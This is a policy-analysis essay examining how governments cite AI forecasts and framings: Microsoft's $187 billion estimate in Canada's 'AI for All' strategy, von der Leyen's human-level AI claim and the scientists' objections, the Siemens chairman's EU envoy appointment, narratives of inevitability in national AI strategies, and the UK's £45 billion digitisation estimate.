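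Readers who knew where the $187 billion figure came from might discount it, since Microsoft sells generative AI to businesses and governments. Microsoft's *Empowering the Future* uses the same figure to introduce training programmes, including a free course for Canadian public servants. It argues that the opportunity would only be meaningful if everyone had the knowledge and abilities to use it. The Government of Canada reasons similarly when it describes low literacy and low trust as the "binding constraints" on adoption. This similarity does not show that Microsoft shaped the strategy, since anyone who wants more people to use AI is likely to recommend training.

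The strategy also omits Microsoft's condition. The study assumed 40% adoption, while the government reports that 12% of businesses use AI now and wants 60% to use it by 2034. If adoption rose in a straight line between those figures, it would be just under 40% in 2030. The $187 billion forecast therefore seems to assume that the strategy roughly succeeds, yet officials placed it in a chapter on the present state of AI in Canada, beside the number of existing jobs and firms. Comparing the adoption rates also makes the forecast look more achievable than it is, because Barry's 40% refers to the work AI could affect, whereas Statistics Canada counts a firm as an adopter even if it uses AI for a single purpose. Microsoft also expected $100 billion a year to go to small and medium-sized firms, but only about 8% of those had adopted AI when the government wrote its strategy.

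The number does not fit well with others in the strategy. Six years of growth at 1.1%, the top of the government's own range, would raise labour productivity by a little under 7%, which is less than Microsoft's 8%. Three pages after the $187 billion, the government promises to help bring about "a 3% increase in GDP, representing nearly $200 billion". Canada's economy produces a little over C$3 trillion a year, and 3% of that is about C$100 billion. The government's sum makes sense only if it adds up the gains of several years, which the strategy does not explain. A reader could easily take it and the $187 billion for separate estimates that confirm each other. The jobs figures are also inconsistent. The government projects "over 250,000" new jobs by 2031 in one place, but promises to help create "up to 250,000" in another.

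Accenture's forecast for 2030 cannot be checked yet, but it looks high. If the 30% and the 40% can be multiplied, as in a task-based estimate, they cover 12% of all work, and output on that work would have to rise by two thirds to lift the whole economy by 8% (own arithmetic). The Productivity Commission's estimate covered slightly more of the economy and came to 4.3% over ten years.

Canadian officials used Microsoft's forecast but did not adopt all of Microsoft's preferred policies. Their strategy includes C$700 million of computing for small firms on Canadian infrastructure, which the government justifies by the danger of relying on foreign cloud companies, of which Microsoft is one of the largest. The officials left out both Microsoft's name and the condition attached to its forecast, whereas British ministers had named the IMF when citing its estimate but altered the condition.

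### From "some expect" to "we expect"

A leader's speech can make a forecast official without any study. On 20 May 2025, at a conference about the EU's next long-term budget, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that the present budget was too rigid because the EU had allocated 90% of it at the start (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). AI was her first example. During the last budget negotiations, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", she said, but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

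A few months earlier in Paris, von der Leyen had said only that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). In May she changed "some" to "we". Reports of the May speech then added claims she had not made. The summary in MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) says she claimed that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, and the headline of Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025) refers to machines that surpass people.

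Her argument hardly depended on the prediction. She said the EU should keep more money uncommitted because it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. That conclusion follows just as well if experts' AI forecasts differ by several decades, and she also cited storms and floods to support it.

The expectation matters more in the AI Continent plan, the Commission's 2025 programme for making Europe a leader in AI. Tech Policy Press quotes the plan as stating that the next generation of advanced models is expected to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The quoted sentence does not identify who expects this. In Paris, von der Leyen had announced "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training very large models. Whether they are worth the money depends a good deal on whether larger models will bring such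 a leap.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission under EU access-to-documents rules for the evidence behind the budget speech. The Commission replied about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it referred to professional knowledge and scientific literature, and cited four people. Three were chief executives, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and Turing Award winner.

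RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the reply contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and the Commission responded that it had clear guidelines for staff on using AI. The link suggests that somebody used a chatbot to look for evidence. They may have done so only when the ICCL's request arrived, though the link alone isn't enough to establish this. If they did, we can learn from the four names what the Commission thought would justify the sentence, but little about what persuaded the speechwriter.

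On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America, and by 14 November more than 200 people had signed it. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints the letter's opening, in which the signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' forecasts as marketing driven by profit and ideology. They named the three executives but not Bengio. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, they wanted her to retract the claim, check companies' marketing carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

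A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning should allow for different scenarios. A LessWrong post, *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, had already interpreted the speech in a similarly generous way, as a sign that the President was moving towards earlier dates on the advice of experts. She probably meant to convey that, but her words "we expect this to happen already next year" are still a prediction.

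The signatories objected that the claim was false and that it came from people who stood to gain if others believed it. The two objections need separate answers.

### How the forecast turned out

The signatories called the claim inaccurate before the year it concerned had begun, but they had good reason to doubt it. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues) had tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

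AI then progressed much faster than the letter implied. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which also settled two other central conjectures in the same field. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents that proof along with a version that a computer can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November and was also made with AI.

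Mathematics may exaggerate the general ability of machines because they can check each step, but results in other fields are also strong. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. The model got 49 right. Predicting world events means weighing incomplete evidence, with no proof to check. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters statistically tied with a team of the ten best AI systems, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The professionals had led by 20 points a question in spring 2025.

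AI's results on paid work are more mixed. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its newest model had reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. That is a large improvement in thirteen months, but professionals still did better on most of the projects. AI is therefore not yet human-level in the usual sense of matching people across most intellectual work.

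Von der Leyen made a narrower claim, that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. It did, and in parts of mathematics it went well past that point. Her forecast was far more accurate than the signatories expected, and the date of 2050, for which she also gave no source, now looks much further from the truth.

A signatory could still argue that solving problems is different from reasoning as people do, because von der Leyen did not say what would count as human reasoning. But a sceptic who predicted in November 2025 that these particular results would not happen would have been wrong about nearly all of them. The results don't show whether AI will make Europe or Canada richer, because a system can prove a theorem without adding to a country's output.

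### Why the source still matters

The objection to relying on Amodei, Huang and Altman is that it skips an independent check, and this holds even if their forecast proves correct. All three run companies that attract investment and customers, including governments, when people expect rapid progress. The Commission has a further reason for caution because it regulates AI companies. L'Indipendente reports that the signatories feared statements like von der Leyen's would weaken the ability of the Commission's staff to judge what AI vendors tell them.

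Company forecasts should be checked because companies have an interest in them, but that interest is a poor reason to assume the forecasts are false. The heads of AI companies see models before outsiders do, and in 2025 they turned out to know something that many academic critics did not. The Commission would have had a worse forecast if it had listened only to the people who signed the letter.

Bengio's presence on the list also weakens the charge that the Commission relied on marketing alone. He does not sell AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation structured to protect its work from commercial pressure, as the Government of Canada notes in its strategy. The letter does not mention that the Commission cited him. Still, citing one independent scientist is much less than asking independent scientists for an assessment, and the signatories were right to ask for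 one.

Von der Leyen could easily have avoided the more obvious fault, which was not telling her audience whose forecast she was using. The public found out only because a campaign group asked. Her wording in Paris was better, because listeners can tell from "some expect" that others disagree, but she could have added a sentence saying who the "some" were. The ICCL published the letter under its own name with a list of signatories, so readers could judge who was speaking.

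Other politicians have made similar claims with less support. Tech Policy Press quotes Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, as saying that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, "what previously made us unique". He offered no evidence. In the same speech he endorsed Huang, who heads an American company that Europe depends on for chips, even though the speech was about strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty, meaning its control over the technology it uses.

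### The Siemens chairman as EU envoy

An adviser with a post in industry can influence which forecasts officials take seriously, even if they bring none of their own. In early June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. The appointment came only weeks after Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules, as Haeck (2026) noted in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*.

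The European Commission said in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that it had chosen Snabe for experience that was not available to the same extent internally. He would be an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027, and the Commission said it had assessed him beforehand to ensure he had no conflict of interest.

Within days, 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns about such a conflict, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. On 10 June four campaign groups asked the Commission to withdraw the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), gives the details:

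- Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, and had recently lobbied to take AI in specific industrial sectors out of the scope of the EU's AI Act.
- Snabe still owned shares worth more than $4 million in C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software, although he had suspended his role on its advisory board.
- He sits on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and his work as envoy includes data centres.
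- He is also on the board of Temasek, a Singaporean investment fund with holdings in Nvidia, Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba.

The groups added that the Commission had not said whether he would step down from the Bloom Energy board or suspend his position at Temasek.

The Commission defended the appointment mainly on procedural grounds. Its spokesperson, Balázs Ujvári, told reporters on 5 June that the Commission has a duty to rule out conflicts whenever it appoints an envoy, and suggested that approval of the appointment meant there was no problem. According to Eunews, Snabe could keep the Siemens chair but would attend fewer board meetings and suspend his roles at C3.ai and Google Cloud. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that further safeguards would apply if he returned to industry after his term, but that the spokesperson gave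 no details when journalists asked about the risks.

These measures limit Snabe's work for the companies but do less about his financial interest in them, since his C3.ai shares will rise or fall with the market for industrial AI whether or not he attends meetings. Attending fewer Siemens meetings is a particularly weak safeguard, because he remains the company's chairman and knows what it wants from the EU.

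The Commission has a case for appointing Snabe, because few people understand how factories use AI without having worked for a company that makes or buys it. A rule against every such link would leave mainly academics and officials. The appointment was also public, so anyone can look up Snabe's positions and object to them, as the campaign groups did. Readers of Canada's strategy, by contrast, have no way of knowing that the $187 billion is based on a Microsoft study. But the Commission could have had Snabe's expertise without the conflict of interest by inviting him to give evidence alongside trade unions, smaller firms and independent researchers.

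He did not have to persuade the Commission that industrial AI was important, because von der Leyen had told the Paris summit more than a year earlier that Europe should concentrate on industrial uses. The campaign groups wrote their letter about a week after his appointment, when they could not yet point to any advice he had given, so their case concerns the risk. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment on 10 September, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

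## How strategies present AI adoption as inevitable and urgent

A forecast like Microsoft's shows only that AI might be worth a great deal of money. That alone does not require a government to act, since firms can buy AI without official encouragement and a country can wait to see what works elsewhere. National strategies argue for action by claiming that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, that other countries are ahead, and that the nation has strengths or values that give it a path of its own. They conclude that the government must lead, and soon.

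Bareis and Katzenbach found this storyline in four countries with very different politics. They closely read 14 documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, in which the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany set out how they meant to steer AI. Few governments put everything in one text, so the collection includes a speech by President Emmanuel Macron, a report of a White House summit and a summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy alongside formal plans. The researchers identified the themes common to all four countries and worked out how those themes fit together as a story. They focused more on how officials argued for budgets and rules than on the budgets and rules themselves.

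This kind of reading relies on judgement, and someone else might have sorted the same passages differently. Guenduez and Mettler (2023) give it some support with a more mechanical method in *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*. They combined their own reading of the AI policies of 33 countries with a statistical program that groups words by topic, and found six common narratives whose prominence varied between countries and over time. This suggests that governments draw on a shared set of narratives, though not a single storyline.

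### From "AI is coming" to "we must lead"

Officials present AI as inevitable in two somewhat inconsistent ways. Some call it a break with the past. The White House quoted President Donald Trump as saying that the country was "on the verge of new technological revolutions". Others present AI as the latest in a series of successes, as one of Trump's advisers did when he moved from American oil and American medicine to machine learning. Both versions describe AI as acting on its own and people as able only to adapt to it.

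Of the four steps, this one has held up best. In 2021 Bareis and Katzenbach called recent advances in AI "severely hyped", and the technology has since gone far beyond what most sceptics expected. But "inevitable" covers two claims. One is that AI will keep improving, which a country like France or Canada cannot prevent. The other is that French hospitals or Canadian manufacturers will use it, which depends on decisions in each hospital and factory. Progress in the laboratories is good evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second.

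Officials then appeal to competition. Bareis and Katzenbach describe how they link technology, economic performance and a society's ability to withstand shocks, so that falling behind in one means falling behind in all three. China's government called AI "a new focus of international competition". The Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the United States with obsolete defences, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. Even the German government, usually dry in tone, wrote that in digital technology "the fast beat the slow".

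The language of a race suits armies and companies that sell AI, since they do compete, and early leaders in the AI market can set standards and take most of the sales. It suits the use of AI less well. A Canadian farmer who maps soil with AI saves about as much fertiliser whether or not German farmers did it first, and the tools get cheaper and better every year, which favours waiting. But waiting also has a drawback, because reorganising work around a new technology takes a long time, as factory owners found with electricity. The urgency therefore depends on whether a government wants to sell AI, arm its forces with it or use it in the wider economy, and strategies tend not to distinguish these aims.

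After describing AI as an unstoppable force, officials conclude that the outcome is still open. AI may bring great benefits or great harm, and the country needs leaders to secure the benefits. Bareis and Katzenbach call this turn "somewhat inconsistent". The two claims are consistent if they mean that a government cannot stop AI's development abroad but can influence how its own country uses it. That is a sensible position for most governments, but it is not a reason to hurry or even to promote adoption. Leadership could also mean keeping AI out of certain uses, as the EU does with its list of prohibited practices.

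### One storyline, four national pictures

The story is much the same in all four countries, but Bareis and Katzenbach found that the future it leads to is not.

| Country | What AI is supposed to bring | The government's own part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Social stability through monitoring and early warning, and help with problems such as an ageing population | Firm central direction |
| United States (under Trump) | Growth, stronger industry and better lives for American workers | Removing barriers so that industry can innovate |
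| France | Human progress, such as earlier diagnosis, care where doctors are scarce and cleaner city transport | Steering AI, and keeping it from becoming a means of control |
| Germany | Better manufacturing under the label "AI made in Germany", along with security, sustainability and self-determination | Shaping the change in line with constitutional values |

Each picture looks much like what the government wanted before it turned to AI. The Trump administration wanted deregulation and the Chinese leadership wanted social control, and each presented its aim as something AI required. If AI dictated what a society must do, the four pictures would be more alike. The differences can be defended, since it is better for a government to fit a technology to its aims than to change its aims to suit the technology. But the government then needs to defend those aims on their merits, not by claiming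 that AI leaves no choice.

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that strategies may lock governments into their plans. Governments attach money, principles and regulations to their picture of the future, and these turn into projects, infrastructure and organisations. Leaders who have publicly promised success then risk their reputations if they turn back. Bareis and Katzenbach write that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road", but they also expect resistance and unforeseen obstacles, from patent disputes to the fall of a government.

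The study did not track spending, so lock-in remains a prediction. Its American documents offer mixed evidence. The study notes that the Trump administration took a substantially different stance on AI after the 2016 election, so a strategy can be easy to reverse. But after the Biden administration took over in 2021, officials continued to write that the country's prosperity depended on technological leadership, so the ambition to lead seems to last longer than any particular strategy.

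### Fear and hope in Europe

Belgium's strategy opens by saying that readers live in exciting times and that AI could free them for family, creativity and the pursuit of happiness. Soon after, it describes the country as "at risk of falling behind". Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) argue in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* that European strategies get their urgency from pairing such promises with warnings.

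They studied 22 strategies from 21 countries, 1,068 pages in all, published between September 2017 and February 2020. One of them also sat on three committees that were drafting strategies, over six months, and they interviewed three policy experts who had helped to write such documents. By "entrainment" they mean that readers' feelings and thoughts come into line with a text as they engage with it. They describe three narratives that work towards this:

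- Drafters attach values to AI. "Good AI" is fair and transparent and assists people, while "bad AI" displaces them or invades their privacy.
- They make it familiar and national. The Czech strategy mentions that a Czech writer, Karel Čapek, coined the word "robot", and the Finnish one reminds readers that they already ask their phones for advice.
- They set fear beside hope and then hand out responsibilities to teachers, designers, companies and ministries, so that the reader has something to do about both.

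The interviews show that at least some of this rhetoric was deliberate. One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled one country where the president imposed the rhetoric and a second where the strategy was about the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. But drafters also wanted to calm people down. One complained of media "hysteria" about AI, which the strategy was supposed to turn into something constructive. Three interviews are too few to establish how common either motive was.

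Bucher and colleagues checked their reading with software that uses a dictionary of emotional words to score sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but most documents also had some negative ones. Austria and Iceland had notably more negative sentences than many other countries. Iceland put its warnings near the beginning, Belgium and Austria spread them throughout, and the German text became emotional only towards the end. The scores confirm that positive and negative passages alternate. However, the software was made for social media posts, and it may well score a dry sentence about cyberattacks as negative even if readers don't find it frightening.

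A larger difficulty is that word scores cannot separate a fair assessment of AI, which would also put risks next to benefits, from an attempt to stir people up. Belgium's drafters, for example, warned that recruitment software can favour men for technical jobs, a real problem that citizens should know about. How drafters respond to the risks is better evidence. A danger of bias or mass unemployment could be a reason to go more slowly, but the strategies that Bucher and colleagues describe treat it as a reason to develop "good AI", and treat the danger of falling behind as a reason to do so fast. The researchers call the resulting tone "comply or perish" and say that it often makes policy look less like an open democratic question than the management of something already in motion.

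The strategies may also resemble each other for more mundane reasons. In December 2018 the European Commission called on all member states to have a strategy by the middle of 2019, so some governments were writing at its request. Guenduez and Mettler suggest that officials who repeat the usual stories are harder to blame if things go wrong, and Bucher and colleagues say their own informal observations of the drafting fit this.

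Textual analysis can establish what officials claimed, in what order and with what emphasis, and interviews can add their reasons for choosing those words. Neither method can show that a claim caused a decision, and Bucher and colleagues say they do not trace effects on behaviour or measure what readers feel. Europe offers a rough test, because nine countries there, including Ireland, Poland and Greece, had no strategy when Bucher and colleagues gathered their documents. If those governments spend as much on AI over the next few years as similar countries with strategies, the texts probably mattered little. If they spend less, it will still be unclear whether the strategies or existing enthusiasm for AI made the difference.

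### What these texts ask of citizens

In *The Political Imaginary of National AI Strategies*, Paltieli (2022) studied the strategies of democratic governments as political texts. He argues that they present AI as a way for democracies to overcome some of their difficulties, and propose a new relationship between citizen and state. In this relationship, citizens are autonomous and control their own data, but the government expects them to share it for the common good. Paltieli calls this vision "collective sovereignty over data" and thinks it helps explain what governments and citizens now expect of one another.

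In *AI for All*, its 2026 strategy, the Government of Canada promises a fundamental right to privacy and more control for people over their personal data. It also calls data "a strategic national asset" and wants to link health records so that researchers and companies can use them. These aims can be reconciled if patients have a real say in who uses their records. The government promises secure systems and strong privacy protection, but the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, objects that the strategy does not mention consulting patients or obtaining their consent.

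*Missing Persons*, a study covering 68 countries and the EU, found that 43 of them had an AI strategy by October 2022, but only 18 had tried to involve citizens in writing it. Thirteen openly invited comments, and four gave evidence that the comments had helped to shape the final text. Canada's government invited comments for its 2026 strategy and writes that the text reflects them, but does not explain which parts changed as a result.

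Urgency gives governments a reason to skip this kind of work. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) makes this case from 31 texts by technology commentators, most of them published in the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts wanted AI to go faster and those who feared catastrophe wanted it stopped, but both demanded immediate action, as did critics concerned about present harms. The paper argues that an emergency leaves no time to discuss what the problem is and hands power to whoever seems best able to respond, in this case usually technology companies.

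Part of their argument is that AI was not advancing as fast as these commentators said, and that part no longer holds after the results of 2026. The rest does not depend on it. Even when change is rapid, a country can have several ways to respond, and voters can reasonably want a say in which one it chooses. But the faster AI moves, the greater the disadvantage of a slow consultation, because companies and other governments keep making decisions in the meantime. So the concern about democracy is a stronger reason to consult early and often than to delay everything until the consultation is over.

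### The argument of Canada's "AI for All"

Canada's strategy presents AI adoption as both inevitable and urgent. Officials write that the transformation "is already underway" and that countries that lead in AI will shape markets, technical standards and the balance of power. They note that about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms use AI, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29 to 42% in the Nordic countries. They base Canada's own path on its famous researchers, clean electricity and a climate that makes data centres cheap to cool. The minister, Evan Solomon, closes his foreword by urging Canadians to seize the moment.

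What makes the document useful as an example is that its central argument is explicit enough to set out as premises:

1. Canadians will benefit from AI by using it.
2. They will use it only if they know how to and trust it.
3. Canadians know little about AI and distrust it. The KPMG and University of Melbourne study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust also ranked it 44th for AI training and literacy.
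4. Low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints" on adoption, meaning the obstacles that hold it back most.
5. The government must therefore raise both, and do so with urgency.

On this basis, the strategy's main targets are to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, increase GDP by 3% and create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031.

The third premise is the best supported. The government also reports that only 24% of Canadians say they have received any AI training, and that slightly more Canadians think AI is harmful to society (36%) than think it is good for society (34%). The argument depends mainly on the first and fourth premises.

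### Does distrust hold adoption back?

The government's own figures raise doubts about whether Canadians need to trust AI before they will use it. Canada ranks near the bottom for trust in AI but 15th in the world for the share of people who use it, at 37%. The two rankings cover different sets of countries, so they can be compared only roughly. Officials might reply that casual use is easy and that trust matters for deeper use at work. They do write that initial adoption has happened but that "deeper, confident integration" has not.

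Among firms that had not adopted AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Officials call this "a translation problem", meaning that firms are waiting for practical applications suited to their industry. That may be true of some firms, but others may have correctly concluded that AI has little to offer them at present. Both groups would give the same survey answer. One way to tell them apart would be to give practical help to a random selection of these firms and see how many adopted AI and kept it after the help ended.

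Adoption has also been rising quickly without any change of policy. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reported that 12.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the year to the second quarter of 2025, twice the 6.1% of a year earlier. A week after the government published its strategy, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put the figure at 19.2%, above the 14.5% of businesses that had planned to use AI by then. Adoption had tripled in two years, before any measure in the strategy could have had an effect and even if low trust was the main obstacle. Better and cheaper tools are a more likely explanation for the growth.

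Reaching the 60% target from 19.2% would take growth of about 5 percentage points a year, and adoption has recently been growing by 6 or 7 (own arithmetic). Growth may well slow once the keenest firms have AI. If it doesn't, Canada would reach the target even without a strategy, and the government could still present that as a success.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives gives two further reasons for not using AI that more training and trust would not remove. The first is technical. Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, makes things up, which is a problem when accuracy matters. This problem is shrinking, and its size varies by task. The second is moral. Some people object to how companies obtained their training data, to the environmental cost, or to handing human judgement to machines, and learning more about AI may strengthen these objections. They do not block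 the government's plans, since a target of 60% leaves room for many people to refuse, but they do mean that some low trust is a considered opinion rather than a gap in knowledge.

Making trust a goal of policy is also a problem because people should trust AI only as far as it deserves, and raising trust in a system that gives bad advice does harm. The government's plans to evaluate AI models openly and certify trustworthy products would give people grounds for trusting some systems and avoiding others. But officials also write of AI that Canadians "need to trust in its promise", and nobody can inspect or certify a promise. They call trust the "north star" of the strategy, yet none of the outcomes they list measures it. This evidence supports the Centre's conclusion that trust is a means to adoption.

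### Does adoption bring the benefit?

The strategy's best examples are particular systems. CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, monitors patients' blood pressure, heart rate and other data, and warns staff hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. After the hospital began using it, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26%, according to a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. In Alberta, hundreds of emergency doctors use an AI "scribe" that takes notes, and see up to 20% more patients per shift.

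These are good reasons to install CHARTWatch and the scribe in other hospitals, but weaker support for adoption in general, because the benefit came from a tool built for a known problem and used by people who could act on its output. A company that puts a chatbot on its website counts towards the 60% just as much as St. Michael's does. Chatbots and other virtual agents are the third most common use, after data analysis and text analysis, reported by 28% of the businesses that use AI.

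The Centre accuses officials of a bait-and-switch. The strategy never defines AI, and the Centre argues that it uses harmless specialised tools to justify data centres that mainly serve generative AI. The complaint is partly fair, because readers cannot tell which kind of AI the 60% refers to. But specialised tools and generative AI are harder to separate than the Centre suggests, since an AI scribe that writes up a consultation uses much the same technology as a chatbot.

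The size of the promised benefit is hard to estimate. If the firms that start using AI as adoption rises from 12% to 60% produced 48% of Canada's output and accounted for the whole 3% rise in GDP, they would have to produce about 6% more on average (own arithmetic). That is plausible for firms that reorganise their work, but optimistic for those that use AI for one small task.

The government forecasts that labour productivity will grow by an extra 0.3 to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts", which adds up to between 2.4 and 9% from 2026 to 2034. The 3% target is therefore near the bottom of the range officials already expect, unless they mean 3% on top of it. They do not say which, and they give no date for reaching the target. The jobs target of "up to 250,000" is even weaker, because any smaller number would meet it and it counts new jobs without subtracting lost ones. The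 strategy acknowledges elsewhere that entry-level roles are shrinking.

### A declaration of belief?

The Centre's article appeared the day after the strategy. It nicknames the strategy "Magnifica Technologia", after *Magnifica Humanitas*, a text on human dignity and AI that Pope Leo XIV had released the month before. It describes the strategy as a statement of faith in the AI industry despite public scepticism. In the Centre's view, the government is committed to adoption on principle, "even (or especially)" where the evidence does not support it.

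Some of the Centre's criticism is unfair to the strategy. The Centre writes that, according to the strategy, adoption will "necessarily" deliver better work and greater wellbeing, but "necessarily" is the Centre's own word. In the strategy's next sentence, officials write that the benefits "do not flow automatically from the technology itself". The Centre also presents AI literacy as technical training, but the government's description of it includes recognising bias and misinformation and deciding for oneself where AI belongs. Finally, the Centre treats the productivity forecast as the whole effect of widespread adoption, although the government excluded the strategy's own effects from it.

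Officials also offer more than belief. They set a dated adoption target that Statistics Canada can check every year. They acknowledge real risks, including that AI will help make decisions about hiring, loans and health care, and that criminals already use deepfakes for sexual abuse. They promise new privacy and online safety laws. Their productivity forecast is restrained, at least at the lower end. The Centre calls it "hardly transformative", which is true of 0.3% a year but much less so of 1.1%. The higher rate would leave output per hour nearly 12% higher after a decade. A government acting on blind faith would have forecast a larger gain or given no range.

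The Centre calls the document one of the best pieces of federal industrial planning in ten years, with a clear vision and measurable objectives. It complains that the laws are still only plans, with no banned uses and no details of enforcement, and an earlier privacy bill failed. The modest forecast answers the charge of exaggeration, but an extra 0.3% a year makes the urgency harder to explain. The strategy's better argument for speed is the country's dependence on foreign computing companies, whose services a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. That argument would hold even if AI's economic benefits turned out small, but it supports building Canadian computing capacity. It does not obviously support getting 60% of businesses to use AI, which would increase the dependence if they bought American products.

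The government has a harder time answering the more serious charge of faith, that evidence does not change its commitment. It says it will have Statistics Canada track the effects of AI on society, jobs and the economy, and will keep updating the plan. But it also writes that the plan is "deliberately built around" principles that include "the central importance of widespread adoption". Evidence can therefore change how the government pursues adoption, but not the goal itself. The government can meet a target for adoption even if firms gain nothing, whereas a disappointing figure would count against the policy if the target were a result such as shorter hospital waits or higher output per hour.

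## How promised benefits steer public spending

Canada's adoption target gives officials a goal but doesn't allocate money. A promised benefit can enter a budget in two ways. Ministers can use it to justify spending, for example by buying AI software because it will make an office more productive. Finance officials can also count it as a saving, by giving that office less money next year because its staff will need fewer hours. To justify spending, the benefit only has to look large and likely. To count as a saving, it needs an amount, a date and a department that agrees to accept a smaller budget, and if the benefit fails to arrive, that department has to cut something else. Governments often use a promise to justify spending without counting it as a saving, as the UK did with a figure of £45 billion a year.

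### How officials arrived at £45 billion

On 21 January 2025, eight days after Clifford's Plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *State of digital government review*, a study of the British government's own technology. The consulting firm Bain & Company supported the work, according to the news site Tech Monitor, and more than 500 leaders in 120 public bodies contributed. DSIT estimated that "full potential digitisation" of public services would bring savings and productivity benefits of over £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7% of public spending. The similar figure of £47 billion in the press release for Clifford's Plan is unrelated and refers to the output of the whole economy.

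DSIT listed the sources of the benefit in the review but gave no amounts for them. Lord Agnew, a former minister, asked for a breakdown in Parliament. Dunton (2025), in *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, reported the reply from Baroness Jones, one of the department's ministers. A second minister, Feryal Clark, sent more detail on 10 April to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* gives the amounts in Clark's letter:

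- £36 billion from simplifying and automating work
- £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels
- £6 billion from using digital checks to reduce fraud and error

These add up to £46 billion. Dunton reports that Jones attributed £10 billion to fraud alone, but the article's introduction and Clark's letter both give £10 billion for online channels and fraud together, so the larger fraud figure is probably a mistake.

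Officials started from an analysis of central government, the NHS and the police, and scaled the result up to the whole public sector. Their estimate for automation ranged from £36 billion to £72 billion, and they used the lower end, which they called conservative. The 4 to 7% in the review probably reflects the same range. If £45 billion is 4% of public spending, the £82 billion total using the higher automation figure is a little over 7% (own arithmetic).

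The lower end of this range is still optimistic. Onwurah said in October 2025 that DSIT had told her committee its method assumed that 100% of routine tasks could be automated. Australia's Productivity Commission, in its own task-based estimate, assumed that AI would pay for itself in 70% of the tasks it could affect. Applying 70% here would reduce the £36 billion to about £25 billion. Officials could fairly answer that "full potential" means the most that automation could achieve, but a government planning its spending needs to know what is likely.

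Clark's letter gave no cost for the benefits and no date, though officials expected them "over the long term". Clark acknowledged that the benefits needed substantial investment and that officials still had to work out how much. The £45 billion is therefore a gross figure, and nobody could say whether it would exceed the cost.

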